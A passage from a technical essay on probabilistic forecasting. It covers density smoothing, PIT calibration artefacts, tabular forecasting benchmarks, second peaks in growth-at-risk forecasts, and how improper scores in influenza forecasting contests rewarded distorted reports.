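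Half of this loss comes from the part of the bump below zero, so moving negative amounts to zero should recover about half of it. In the table, this recovers between 32% and 54%. The rest remains because the smoothed forecast still assigns some of the probability of a dry day to small positive amounts. A better fix would leave the point mass unchanged and smooth only the positive amounts.

These results agree with the theory for proper scores, which penalise a forecast for smoothing over a real jump as well as for adding a false one. However, the conformal forecast based on HRES had a CRPS of 0.850, even with negative amounts moved to zero. This is 0.118 worse than EasyUQ, a gap about four times as large as the increase from smoothing. The conformal forecast uses the same distribution shape every day, which cannot always fit because rainfall is more uncertain on days with a wet forecast.

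### When smoothing repairs something else

Walz and colleagues also applied both versions to neural networks on ten standard machine-learning datasets. Smoothing improved the CRPS or left it the same to two decimal places on the seven datasets whose outcomes take many different values, with all three networks they used. The unsmoothed version was better in six of the nine comparisons on the other three datasets, which have few distinct outcomes.

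Some of the improvements are too large for roughness to explain. On the Boston housing data, the improvement depended heavily on the network and how long it trained.

| Network | EasyUQ | Smooth EasyUQ | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 40 passes through the data | 1.69 | 1.64 | 3% |
| One layer, 400 passes | 1.75 | 1.60 | 9% |
| Two layers, 4,000 passes | 2.07 | 1.66 | 20% |

Smoothing an ideal fifty-member ensemble improves its CRPS by only about 0.5%, so a 20% gain suggests that the forecasts were much too narrow. EasyUQ learned its distributions from the network's training data, and a network that has nearly memorised its training data makes unusually small errors on them. The smoothing bandwidth was chosen on separate data, so smoothing could correct for this by widening the forecasts. A method that widened them without smoothing might have done just as well.

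The wine-quality data show how the log score can exaggerate the benefit of a bumpy density. Each wine receives one of only six grades, with no values possible between them. With the 40-pass network, Smooth EasyUQ had a log score of 0.48, while four competing methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Its CRPS of 0.32 was only slightly better than their 0.34 to 0.36, and slightly worse than the 0.31 of the unsmoothed version. Much of the lead in log score probably comes from bumps in the density centred on the six grades.

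### Spikes in the PIT histogram

Many studies report that isotonic distributional regression gives well-calibrated forecasts, but they usually check this with histograms of 10 to 20 bins. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 bins and finds a pattern that was not visible in the coarser histograms.

Their weather data are three-day forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground, from an AI-based weather model. At each of 2,048 grid points, they fitted EasyUQ to four years of data and tested it on 732 forecast times in 2020. With 17 bins, the histogram of about 1.5 million PIT values looked nearly flat. With 100 bins, it had clear spikes at ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼ and ¾, and more values than expected near 0 and 1.

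Biegert and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They drew a predictor X uniformly between 0 and 10 and an outcome from a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution on the positive numbers) whose shape and scale depended on X. They generated 5,000 pairs, fitted the method to 80% of them and computed PIT values for the rest. Repeating this 2,000 times gave 2 million PIT values. Each fraction's frequency was roughly proportional to one over its denominator, so ½ was about one and a half times as common as ⅓.

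The spikes come from pooling. In our five-day example, the method pools the days with forecasts of 7°C and 8°C, and the fitted CDF is ½ everywhere between 7.1°C and 8.2°C. If a new day has a forecast of 7.5°C and an outcome in that range, its PIT is exactly ½. In general, the PIT is r/m, where m is the number of past days in the pool and r is the number of those days with outcomes at or below the new one. This does not hold when the forecast falls between two pools, which happened in about 1.1% of the simulated cases.

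Only pools of even size can produce a PIT of ½, only those with sizes divisible by three can produce ⅓, and only those with sizes divisible by five can produce ⅖. If the pool sizes vary widely, a fraction with denominator q is possible for about one size in q, which gives the observed frequencies. Small pools contribute most to the spikes. If each value of r is equally likely, a pool of two gives a PIT of ½ one time in three, while a pool of 200 does so one time in 201. The randomised PIT, which corrects for jumps in a CDF, does not remove the spikes, because a continuous outcome almost never lands exactly on a jump.

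Coarse bins hide the spikes by mixing them with many other values. If 0.5% of the PIT values are extra values at exactly ½, they make a bin that should hold 1% of the values 50% taller, but they raise one of 17 bins by only about 9%. Fine bins need a lot of data, and Biegert and colleagues note that the pattern is noisier for a single fit. A forecaster at one location might therefore never see the pattern.

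Smoothing removed the spikes and hardly changed the CRPS.

| Data | CRPS before smoothing | CRPS after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.4397 | 0.4395 |
| Simulation | 4.1591 | 4.1654 |

The CRPS improved by 0.05% on the wind data and worsened by 0.15% in the simulation, which fits its low sensitivity to fine detail.

But smoothing also caused other clear departures from uniformity that were absent from the original histograms. Biegert and colleagues could not trace these to the isotonic fits. The bandwidth may be responsible, since they used one bandwidth for all the wind data (the median of the best values at 250 grid points) and one for the whole simulation. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the outcome is 2 when X = 1 and about 14 when X = 10, so no single bandwidth suits both cases. Smoothing also places some probability below zero, where neither wind speeds nor gamma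 outcomes can fall, which makes PIT values close to 0 too rare.

Biegert and colleagues also tried joining the steps of the CDF with straight lines. In the simulation, this removed the spikes and left a roughly flat histogram, except for extra values at 0 and 1, because the lines do not extend beyond the past outcomes. The resulting density is very uneven, since it has a separate bar for every gap between neighbouring past outcomes. In our earlier calculation, a similar straight-line method for recalibration worsened the log score by about 0.42. So the repair that worked best for calibration probably gives a poor density. Biegert and colleagues describe smoothing these forecasts while keeping them calibrated as an open problem.

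### Stepped and smooth forecasts of wind gusts

Forecasting methods rarely differ only in smoothness. For example, *Bayesian Additive Regression Tree Copula Processes for Scalable Distributional Prediction* (Wenkel, Smith and Klein, 2026) describes its density forecasts as smoother, sharper and/or better located than those of competing methods. The forecasts were also more accurate at all quantiles on five real datasets. Better location or sharpness alone could explain this result, so it is weak evidence that smoothness improves accuracy.

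A study of wind gusts separates the possible causes somewhat better. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, compared eight ways of correcting a 20-member ensemble at 175 German weather stations. They fitted the methods to data from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 2016. Three of the methods use the same basic neural network but express the forecast in different ways:

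- a truncated logistic distribution, which has a smooth density above zero,
- a smooth quantile function made of polynomials, and
- a histogram with 20 bins.

The networks significantly outperformed the other methods. Like the networks, the other methods included both smooth forecasts, such as a fitted logistic curve, and stepped ones, such as isotonic distributional regression. All eight methods gave calibrated forecasts, and using weather variables other than gusts significantly improved performance. The main differences in performance therefore depended more on the information and the learning method than on the smoothness of the density.

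The histogram network did depend on its bins. With equal bins 0.5 metres per second wide, it produced physically inconsistent forecasts, so Schulz and Lerch instead started with one bin for each observed value and merged bins until 20 were left. The network was trained with the log score of the bin probabilities, which may help to explain the problem. This score depends only on the probability of the bin containing the outcome, so it does not reward similar heights in neighbouring bins. Wider bins contain more past outcomes, which leaves less room for random differences between bins.

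### Benchmarks for tables of data

ScoringBench, the benchmark from Landsgesell and colleagues, covers a much wider range of methods. Its September 2026 results include 51 models on 101 datasets, with at most 2,400 training cases and 600 test cases in each split. Some are large pretrained models, such as TabPFN, which predicts a probability for each bin of a grid, and TabICLv2, which predicts quantiles. Others fit a named distribution, add conformal errors to a prediction, or use flexible neural densities. The benchmark ranks the models on each dataset and averages the ranks.

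The table shows the overall ranks of five models under three measures. The 90% interval score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The root mean squared error uses only the predicted mean.

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal method | 31 | 32 | 30 |
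| TabPFN v2.6 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| NGBoost with a normal distribution | 38 | 35 | 37 |
| Forest diffusion, a tree-based generative model | 41 | 50 | 34 |

Forest diffusion ranks 16 places lower on the interval score than on the squared error, so its predicted means are evidently better than its intervals. The conformal method lowered TabICLv2 by 19 places under the CRPS. TabICLv2 already learned its quantiles by minimising an approximation of the CRPS, so the calibration step had little to correct and could easily do harm. The rankings exaggerate some of these differences because many of the leading models have almost identical scores.

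The shifts in this table are weak evidence about roughness, because all three measures are insensitive to fine detail in the density. Landsgesell and colleagues made a more relevant comparison by training copies of TabPFN v2.5 further on different scores. Ranked by the CRPS, the copy trained on the CRPS came 7th, those trained on the quadratic score and the log score of the bins came 23rd and 25th, and the original model came 24th. Training on a density-based score therefore barely changed the model's rank, though the differences in the CRPS itself between these copies were negligible.

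Density-based scores would be more revealing, but ScoringBench computes them only after the conversion to equal bins described earlier. Landsgesell and colleagues call this conversion "effectively a smoothing scheme".

Such a conversion might hide roughness in a forecast. The rippled forecast from earlier, whose peaks are 0.63°C apart, has a log score gap of 0.223. Bins 0.3°C wide would reduce the gap to about 0.08, and bins 0.6°C wide would reduce it to about 0.015, most of which comes from the flat tops of the bins rather than the ripple. Models that already produce histograms keep their own bins, so the benchmark can smooth one model's density while leaving another's unchanged. A model's lead under a density-based score may then partly reflect the conversion.

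*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compares TabPFN and TabICL with a wide range of density methods on 39 datasets. In a simulation where the true density has two peaks, TabPFN found both with 200 training cases. A spline-based neural density and a method that adds up cosine waves needed considerably more data, and still showed false peaks or roughness at moderate sample sizes. These last two methods build their densities from smooth curves, so using smooth components does not prevent wiggles.

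The main measure on the real datasets was the quadratic score, which is sensitive to wiggles in the predicted density. The table gives the average rank of selected methods. The datasets with 20,000 cases are a subset of 16.

| Method | Form of density | 1,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | Bins, interpolated before scoring | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| TabICL | Quantiles, interpolated before scoring | 2.6 | 2.9 |
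| Spline-based neural density | Smooth curve | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Network with bins | Flat steps | 9.1 | 5.8 |

At 20,000 cases, a network that mixes normal curves and the network with bins tied at an average rank of 5.8, although the first predicts a smooth density and the second a stepped one. With enough data, bins can be narrow without being noisy. With only 50 cases, a linear model with t-distributed errors had an average rank of 6.6, better than the 7.0 of TabICL, one of the large pretrained models. This agrees with the simulations, where a formula with few parameters did best on small samples if its shape was about right.

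The pretrained models also had the best log score and CRPS on most datasets, so the three scores largely agreed about which methods were best. This is consistent with our calculations, where ranks reversed only when two forecasts had similar locations and spreads. Here the leading models were probably better in several ways. Izbicki and Rodrigues also interpolated TabPFN's bins onto a grid of 200 points before scoring, which replaces the steps with sloping lines and removes some of the roughness that the quadratic score would otherwise penalise.

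In their largest test, Izbicki and Rodrigues used sky survey data to estimate the redshifts of galaxies, a measure of distance. TabPFN, a pretrained model, outperformed every competing method using 50,000 galaxies, while the others were trained on all 500,000. As the samples grew, however, neural networks trained specifically for a dataset were sometimes better calibrated than the pretrained models, even where the pretrained models had better scores. Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest recalibrating the pretrained models afterwards, which would need a smooth recalibration map to avoid making their densities rough.

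## Economic forecasts with one peak or two

Weather forecasters can check a bump in a predicted density against thousands of past outcomes. Economists who predict US GDP growth have about two hundred quarters of data and only a few recessions, so the shape of their predicted density depends largely on the method they choose. The most popular method always produces one peak, even if the true density has two.

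### A smooth curve through four quantiles

Central banks and finance ministries want to know both the most likely value of growth and how bad it might be. A common measure of the downside, growth at risk, is the 5% quantile of the predicted growth distribution. The usual way to estimate it comes from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019).

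The method has two steps. The first is quantile regression, which fits a separate equation for each quantile:

quantile = a + b × current growth + c × financial conditions.

The fit for the 5% quantile weights errors by 0.95 when growth was below the prediction and by 0.05 when it was above, so about 5% of past outcomes fall below the fitted values. The measure of financial conditions is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which combines 105 indicators and starts in 1973. Higher values mean tighter conditions. When conditions tightened, the lower quantiles of growth fell sharply, while the upper ones hardly moved.

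The second step turns the quantiles into a density. Adrian and colleagues explain that approximation error and estimation noise make this difficult to do directly, so they fit a skewed t distribution:

f(y) = (2/σ) · t(z; ν) · T( αz √((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1 ), with z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here t and T are the density and CDF of Student's t distribution. The parameters μ and σ set the location and scale, α sets the skew, and ν sets how heavy the tails are. Each quarter's four parameters are the ones that best match the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

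The skewed t distribution has four parameters, so fitting it to four quantiles leaves no data to test its shape. Suppose the quantiles are −4%, 0%, 3% and 5%. Half the probability lies between 0% and 3%, but the quantiles don't show how it is spread within that range. It could form a single hump, or 24% could lie between 0% and 1%, 2% between 1% and 2%, and 24% between 2% and 3%. The skewed t distribution gives one peak in both cases.

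Economists still use this approach. An example in *FARS* (2025), a software package for such forecasts, fits skewed t densities to five quantiles estimated from 58 periods. It then reports growth at risk at the 1% level, although fewer than one of 58 outcomes would be expected to fall that low. *Calibrated quantile prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (2024) warns that existing methods often give poorly calibrated estimates of the tails, and proposes a conformal correction.

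### The same regressions without the skewed t

Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, keep the first step and replace the second. They estimate 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, join them with straight lines in the CDF, and attach normal tails beyond the outermost quantiles. Between the tails, the density therefore consists of flat steps and can have several peaks.

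They first tested the method on simulated data with a known distribution. The table gives the average log score gap.

| True density | Outcomes | Skewed t | 19 quantiles, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two peaks | 100 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Two peaks | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

More data did not help the skewed t distribution when the true distribution had two peaks. The peaks were at least five standard deviations apart, which made this an easy case for the other method.

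Mitchell and colleagues then applied both methods to US growth from 1973 to 2015. The two gave similar estimates of how bad growth would be in the worst 5% of cases. But in the forecasts for 2008, the straight-line method showed more than one peak, while the skewed t distribution showed a single peak with a long left tail. A formal test rejected a single peak much more often when the regressions included financial conditions, especially in recessions.

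A density built from many quantiles might also have false peaks. In simulations where the true density had one peak, the same test found false peaks with 25 outcomes but almost none with more than 50. This is only partly reassuring, because the test measures how far a CDF is from the nearest one-peaked CDF and so can miss narrow bumps. The simulations also estimated quantiles without predictors, whereas in the real forecasts each quantile depends on financial conditions through its own slope.

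Small errors in those slopes matter most when conditions are extreme. Suppose two neighbouring gaps between quantiles are both 0.4 percentage points in average conditions, when the index is zero. Each gap holds 5% of the probability, so the density is 0.125 in both. If one gap widens by 0.1 for each unit of the index and the other narrows by 0.05, then at an index of 3 the gaps are 0.7 and 0.25, and the densities are 0.07 and 0.20. So a difference in slopes that has no effect in an average quarter can produce a peak in a crisis, whether the difference is real or noise.

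### Peaks from similar quarters in the past

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics*, had already found second peaks with a different method. They predict growth and financial conditions together. Each past quarter contributes a normal density centred on the values that followed it, with more weight on quarters that resemble the present. They use a bandwidth of about half a standard deviation for every variable, which gave the best out-of-sample log score.

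In ordinary times the predicted distribution had one peak and was roughly normal. Extra peaks appeared during the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation in the early 1980s, after the stock market crash of 1987, during the collapse of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, and from late 2007. The forecast made in the third quarter of 2008 had a smaller peak at growth close to zero and a larger one at a deep contraction. By the third quarter of 2009 the distribution had only one peak again.

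Economic theory gives some reason to expect two peaks. In models of bank runs, an economy under stress can either recover or collapse, with little in between. But Adrian and colleagues point out that two peaks do not prove that the economy has two equilibria, because financial constraints that sharply amplify shocks can also produce them.

Second peaks could also arise because so few past quarters resemble the current one. With a bandwidth of half a standard deviation, a quarter whose financial conditions were one standard deviation away from today's gets 14% of the weight of an exact match, and one two standard deviations away gets 0.03%. In a severe crisis, only a handful of quarters therefore get much weight. Two equal normal bumps form separate peaks if their centres are more than two bandwidths apart, which here is one standard deviation of growth. If only two past quarters had weight,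 equally shared, and growth after each was an independent draw from a normal distribution with the long-run standard deviation, then by our calculation the forecast would have two peaks 48% of the time, although the true density has one. As in Jewson's temperature forecasts, a bandwidth that is the same for all occasions is too small for unusual ones.

Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can predict two peaks only if the data include both kinds of outcome. In the 1970s, financial tightening sometimes led to a deep recession and sometimes to a mild one. The forecasts for 2008 relied on a few such episodes.

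### Out-of-sample scores

Mitchell and colleagues compared forecasts for 1993 to 2015, fitting each one only to earlier data. We converted their results to penalties. The third method applies the straight-line approach to Bayesian regressions that pull uncertain coefficients strongly towards zero. The fourth uses a staircase CDF instead of straight lines and pulls the coefficients less strongly towards zero.

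| Method | Log score, one quarter ahead | CRPS, one quarter ahead | Log score, one year ahead | CRPS, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed t | 2.24 | 1.27 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Straight lines | 2.47 | 1.26 | 2.05 | 0.97 |
| Straight lines, strong shrinkage | 2.23 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 0.96 |
| Staircase | 3.05 | 1.24 | 3.29 | 0.97 |

The differences between methods are not statistically significant, and the 2008 crisis dominates the average log scores. The staircase method again shows how little the CRPS depends on the density. Its CRPS is among the best, but its log score is by far the worst, probably because it represents the tails poorly.

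The skewed t forecasts failed a PIT test of calibration at both horizons, while the PIT values of the straight-line method with strong shrinkage were closer to uniform. This difference does not show that the second peaks were right, because errors in location, spread or tails also distort PIT values. For every method, the PIT values were closer to uniform when the forecasts left out financial conditions, which are the main source of the second peaks.

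Including the index of financial conditions worsened the one-quarter log score of the plain straight-line method from 2.33 to 2.47 but improved its CRPS from 1.29 to 1.26. With strong shrinkage, both scores improved. This suggests that the index contains useful information but that estimating its effect on 19 separate quantiles adds a lot of noise.

The results for the method based on similar quarters are also mixed. Adrian and colleagues compared it with two linear models, one with normal errors and one with errors of any shape. Their method was better calibrated, and it had a better log score in normal times, when its forecasts had only one peak. In the 2008 crisis it did better at longer horizons but worse than both linear models one quarter ahead, where the second peak was clearest. They explain that the method treated the crisis as an outlier and gave it a low probability.

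### How many recessions would it take?

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, doubt that the data can reveal even the simpler features of the distribution. They fitted a skewed t distribution to US growth from 1975 to 2019 and let its location, scale and skew vary with economic and financial conditions. They could estimate only the mean precisely. The estimated risk of a recession changed substantially over time, but almost entirely because the mean changed.

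The data did not even determine the direction of the long-run skew. A low mean with positive skew fit about as well as a high mean with negative skew, but the first possibility disappeared when the sample started in 1980, a five-year change in the start date. Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella (2023), in *Modeling and forecasting macroeconomic downside risk*, partly disagree. They find significant changes in skewness over time, using a skewed t distribution that also allows only one peak.

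Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimated the properties of a one-peaked density and did not test for a second peak. But a second peak is a finer feature than skewness, so it should usually be harder to detect. We can calculate how much harder in a simple case, where the true density has two equal peaks and the forecast is a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. The last column uses the same criterion as before, that the expected difference in log score should be twice its standard error.

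| Density midway between the peaks | Log score gap | Increase in CRPS | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below the peaks | 0.04 | 0.5% | About 180 |
| 76% below the peaks | 0.19 | 2.4% | About 31 |

These figures apply when both densities are known exactly and every outcome comes from a two-peaked quarter. The comparison for 1993 to 2015 covers 92 quarters, only about nine of them in recession, so even a deep trough between the peaks would be hard to confirm.

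### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996. Coloured bands spread out from the most likely path, and each vertical slice is a two-piece normal distribution. This consists of the left half of one normal curve and the right half of another, scaled to meet at the peak. If the two halves have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

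probability below the peak = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

mean − peak = √(2/π) · (σ₂ − σ₁).

With a peak at 2%, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.5, the chance of inflation below 2% is 40% and the mean is 2.4%. The Bank's policymakers could choose the peak, the spread and the skew, but the formula did not allow a second peak.

This matters when policymakers expect one of two distinct outcomes. Suppose they think inflation will be near 1% or near 4%, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points around each. They then see a 7% chance of inflation between 2% and 3%. A symmetric fan chart with the same mean and variance would show a 24% chance, and its darkest band would cover the least likely values between 1% and 4%.

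Critics of the early fan charts focused mainly on their calibration. Kenneth Wallis found in 2003 that the forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but those for a year ahead were too wide and gave too much probability to high inflation. A more flexible shape would not by itself have corrected either error.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts and make more use of alternative scenarios. The Bank has since published scenarios alongside its main forecast. Scenarios can describe two distinct outcomes, but scoring rules can't evaluate them unless they come with probabilities.

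### Survey forecasts in bins

Surveys of professional forecasters usually ask for the probability that inflation or growth will fall in each of several ranges. The answers form a histogram, and economists often fit a smooth curve to it by matching the curve's CDF to the cumulative probabilities at the edges of the bins. For example, a forecaster might give 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% to the four one-point bins between 0% and 4%. A normal curve with mean 2% and standard deviation 0.78 exactly matches the cumulative probabilities at the three inner edges.

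The shape of the histogram depends on where the bins start. The same normal curve gives two equally tall bars with these bins, but one bar of 48% between two of 23% if the edges are at 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5% and 3.5%. If a forecaster puts probability in only two bins, the histogram hardly determines the curve. With 50% in each of the bins on either side of 2%, normal curves with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 fit almost equally well, although the first is three times as high at its peak. Economists often fit a triangle in such cases.

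Forecasters also tend to round their probabilities to multiples of 5% or 10%. If the bins are equally wide, rounding alone cannot create a second peak, because a larger probability never rounds to less than a smaller one. But adjusting the rounded figures so that they add up to 100% can create one. Rounding also turns small tail probabilities into zeros, which give an infinite log score if the outcome falls there.

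Averaging forecasters who disagree can produce two peaks even if none of them predicts two. If half the forecasters give one normal distribution and half give another, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the average has two peaks whenever the means differ by more than one point. Mitchell and colleagues cite Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, who found several peaks in combined US survey forecasts of growth around turning points such as the 2008 recession. Their finding agrees with the regression results, but the peaks may partly reflect forecasters' disagreement about whether a recession had begun.

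In 2011, Boero, Smith and Wallis examined how to score such histograms, using the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters. They concluded that the ranked probability score has clear advantages over the alternatives. This score is the CRPS for bins, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual cumulative probabilities. Suppose the outcome falls in the last of four bins, and two forecasters each gave that bin 20%. One put the remaining 80% in the third bin, and the other put it in the first. Their log and quadratic scores are the same, but their ranked probability scores are 0.64 and 1.92. The ranked probability score also needs no fitted curve, so it does not depend on how the histogram is smoothed. For the same reason, it cannot be used to check whether a peak inside a bin is real.

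### Telling a real second peak from an artefact

A real second peak should reappear in new data, and removing it should worsen the score on outcomes the forecaster did not use. An artefact tends to change with the bandwidth, the bins or the number of quantiles.

The second peaks in growth forecasts pass some of these checks. They appear in the 2008 recession with two quite different methods, although both use the same growth figures and financial index. Mitchell and colleagues report that using more than 19 quantiles did not change the results. When they added better predictors, the forecasts became more accurate and perhaps more symmetric in recessions, but several peaks remained. The peaks were less pronounced in out-of-sample forecasts, and with the method based on similar quarters they appeared one quarter later.

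The evidence from scores is weaker, because the methods in these comparisons differ in their tails and predictors as well as their peaks. A more direct test would replace each two-peaked forecast with a one-peaked forecast that has the same mean, variance and tails, and compare their log scores in periods of financial stress. There are probably too few US data for this, but data from other countries could help. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues count 99 country-years of banking crises in 13 advanced economies between 1980 and 2016, compared with two separate crises in the United States.

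A forecaster who is unsure whether the second peak is real can average the two densities to get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. If the second peak has a 50% chance of being real, the shallow trough in the earlier table is only about 1% below the peaks after averaging, instead of 20%, and the deep trough is about 30% below them, instead of 76%.

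## Forecasting contests and platforms

Forecasters who compete for rank or money have a reason to report whatever density the scoring rule rewards. In the US influenza contests, the organisers changed the score twice within a few years, and each change altered the best density shape to report.

### The PASCAL challenge

PASCAL, a European research network, ran an early contest in probabilistic prediction for machine-learning methods. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) reports that the organisers wanted to know whether algorithms could give good probabilistic predictions as well as good single numbers, so they scored both. The regression tasks used the log score. Twenty groups entered before the December 2004 deadline.

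Gneiting and Raftery report that entrants in this challenge lowered their log penalty by placing narrow spikes of probability density on recurring values. This gain has no limit, so an entrant could overtake a rival who had better forecasts of all the other outcomes.

The team that won on one of the regression datasets later argued that a proper score does not guarantee that a contest finds the best methods. They recommended a score that accounts for distance, such as the CRPS. Such a score limits the reward for spikes, but it would have given entrants little reason to remove false ripples.

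### A flu score with a tolerance

The CDC's FluSight contests began in the 2013–14 season. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* records that the organisers judged the first season's entries qualitatively, introduced the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 season. Teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, and the timing and height of its peak. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* explains that, for the percentages, teams gave a probability to each 0.1-percentage-point bin from 0 to 13% and to a single bin for everything above 13%.

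The modified rule, the multibin log score, also gives credit for probability in nearby bins. If the outcome falls in bin y, the penalty is

−ln( p₍y−d₎ + … + p₍y₎ + … + p₍y+d₎ ),

where each p is the reported probability of a bin and d is the tolerance. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* used d = 1 for every target. The organisers later chose d = 5 for the percentages, so that a forecast received credit for probability within about half a percentage point of the outcome, and d = 1 for the weeks.

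A team with a mean penalty of 0.30 gave a geometric mean probability of 74% to values close enough to count as correct. Supporters said that the score measured "accuracy of practical significance", and it changed little when the CDC later corrected its figures.

But the score is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that next week's percentage is equally likely to fall in any of the 22 bins between 2.0% and 4.2%. The forecaster could instead report a 50% chance each for 2.5–2.6% and 3.6–3.7%, and zero for everything else. Each of the 22 bins is within five bins of exactly one of these spikes, so the penalty is always −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The honest forecast has the same penalty near the middle of the range but a larger one near the ends, where part of the tolerance extends beyond the range, so its expected penalty overall is 0.85. Under the ordinary log score, the honest forecast has a penalty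 of ln 22 = 3.09, while the spikes have an infinite expected penalty.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives similar examples for the peak week, where d = 1. The table shows two of them, with the signs reversed so that smaller scores are better.

| | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded belief, reported honestly | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0.45 |
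| Best report for that belief | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Flatter belief, reported honestly | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.64 |
| Best report for that belief | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.46 |

With the flatter belief, the best report gives zero probability to the week the forecaster considers most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster thinks week 2 is most likely but does best by giving about 91% to week 3.

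### Why the best report is jagged

Bracher explains these results by comparing the multibin score with the ordinary log score. Let q₍t₎ be the average of the 2d + 1 reported probabilities centred on bin t. The sum in the multibin formula is then (2d + 1) · q₍y₎, so

multibin penalty = −ln q₍y₎ − ln(2d + 1).

Apart from a constant, this is the log score of a blurred version of the reported forecast. Because the log score is proper, forecasters get their best expected score when the blurred version matches their belief. They should therefore report a forecast sharper than their belief to offset the blurring.

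If blurring some report gives exactly the forecaster's belief, that report's penalty is the ordinary log score of the belief minus ln(2d + 1). Brehmer and Gneiting's general repair for improper scores takes the forecaster's belief, finds the best distortion of it and scores that instead, so it would give the ordinary log score in such cases.

The blurring also explains the gaps and spikes. Averaging over eleven neighbouring bins removes any ripple that repeats every eleven bins, or 1.1 percentage points. Away from the ends of the range, a flat forecast therefore gets the same multibin score as one with all its probability in equal spikes 1.1 points apart. The CRPS penalises such spikes slightly.

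### Rescoring real flu forecasts

Bracher also tested the problem on real forecasts, the Los Alamos National Laboratory team's national forecasts for 2016–17. The team had performed well over several years. Bracher replaced each forecast with the report that would have been best if the forecast were the team's true belief, then scored both versions against the outcomes. The last column shows our calculation of how much more probability, in geometric mean, the altered forecasts were credited with.

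| Target | Penalty as submitted | Penalty as altered | Extra probability credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 | 12% |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 | 7% |
| Four weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 | 5% |
| Onset week | 0.39 | 0.33 | 6% |
| Peak week | 0.48 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Peak height | 0.62 | 0.59 | 3% |

Scores improved for every target, although the alterations used no information about influenza beyond the original forecasts. The altered one-week forecasts consisted of many spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher considered unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

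This shows only what a team could have gained. Bracher strongly doubts that participants consciously gamed the score, but says they might have done so unknowingly, because forecasters commonly tune their methods to the score they will face. At least one team mostly avoided this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes a contest entry whose developers chose their ensemble weights and did most of their internal evaluation using the ordinary log score, because it is proper.

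Accidental gaming would probably not produce spikes. Suppose a team reports a normal curve and tunes only its width. Blurring over eleven bins adds a variance of 10 squared bins, or 0.1 squared percentage points. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 points, the team scores best by reporting about √(0.25 − 0.10) = 0.39. This lowers the expected penalty by roughly 0.025. The density would look smooth, so a roughness check would not detect the distortion, but the PIT histogram would be U-shaped.

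### From bins to quantiles

Bracher first published the criticism as a letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had already acknowledged that the score was improper, replied by discussing which scores are useful in public health. Bracher proposed ranking the teams by a proper score and publishing more easily understood measures beside it, which allows for both concerns. The CDC could still report how much probability each team put within half a point of the outcome, as long as the ranking did not depend on it.

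The contest switched to the ordinary log score of a single bin in 2019–20. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. The new rule still capped the penalty at 10, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the capped score is also improper. Any probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, receives the same penalty as a probability of zero, so a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by moving such small amounts to more likely bins. By our calculation, the reduction with 131 bins is at most about 0.006, far less than the gains from gaming the multibin score.

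The COVID-19 pandemic brought a different format. Bracher and colleagues, who by then included Reich, explain that case and death counts varied too much between places and over time for one set of bins to work. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States, therefore asked teams for 23 quantiles, from the 1% level to the 99% level. The quantiles form a median m and eleven central intervals. The hub's score, the weighted interval score, is

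( ½ |y − m| + ∑ [ (α/2) · width + miss ] ) / 11.5,

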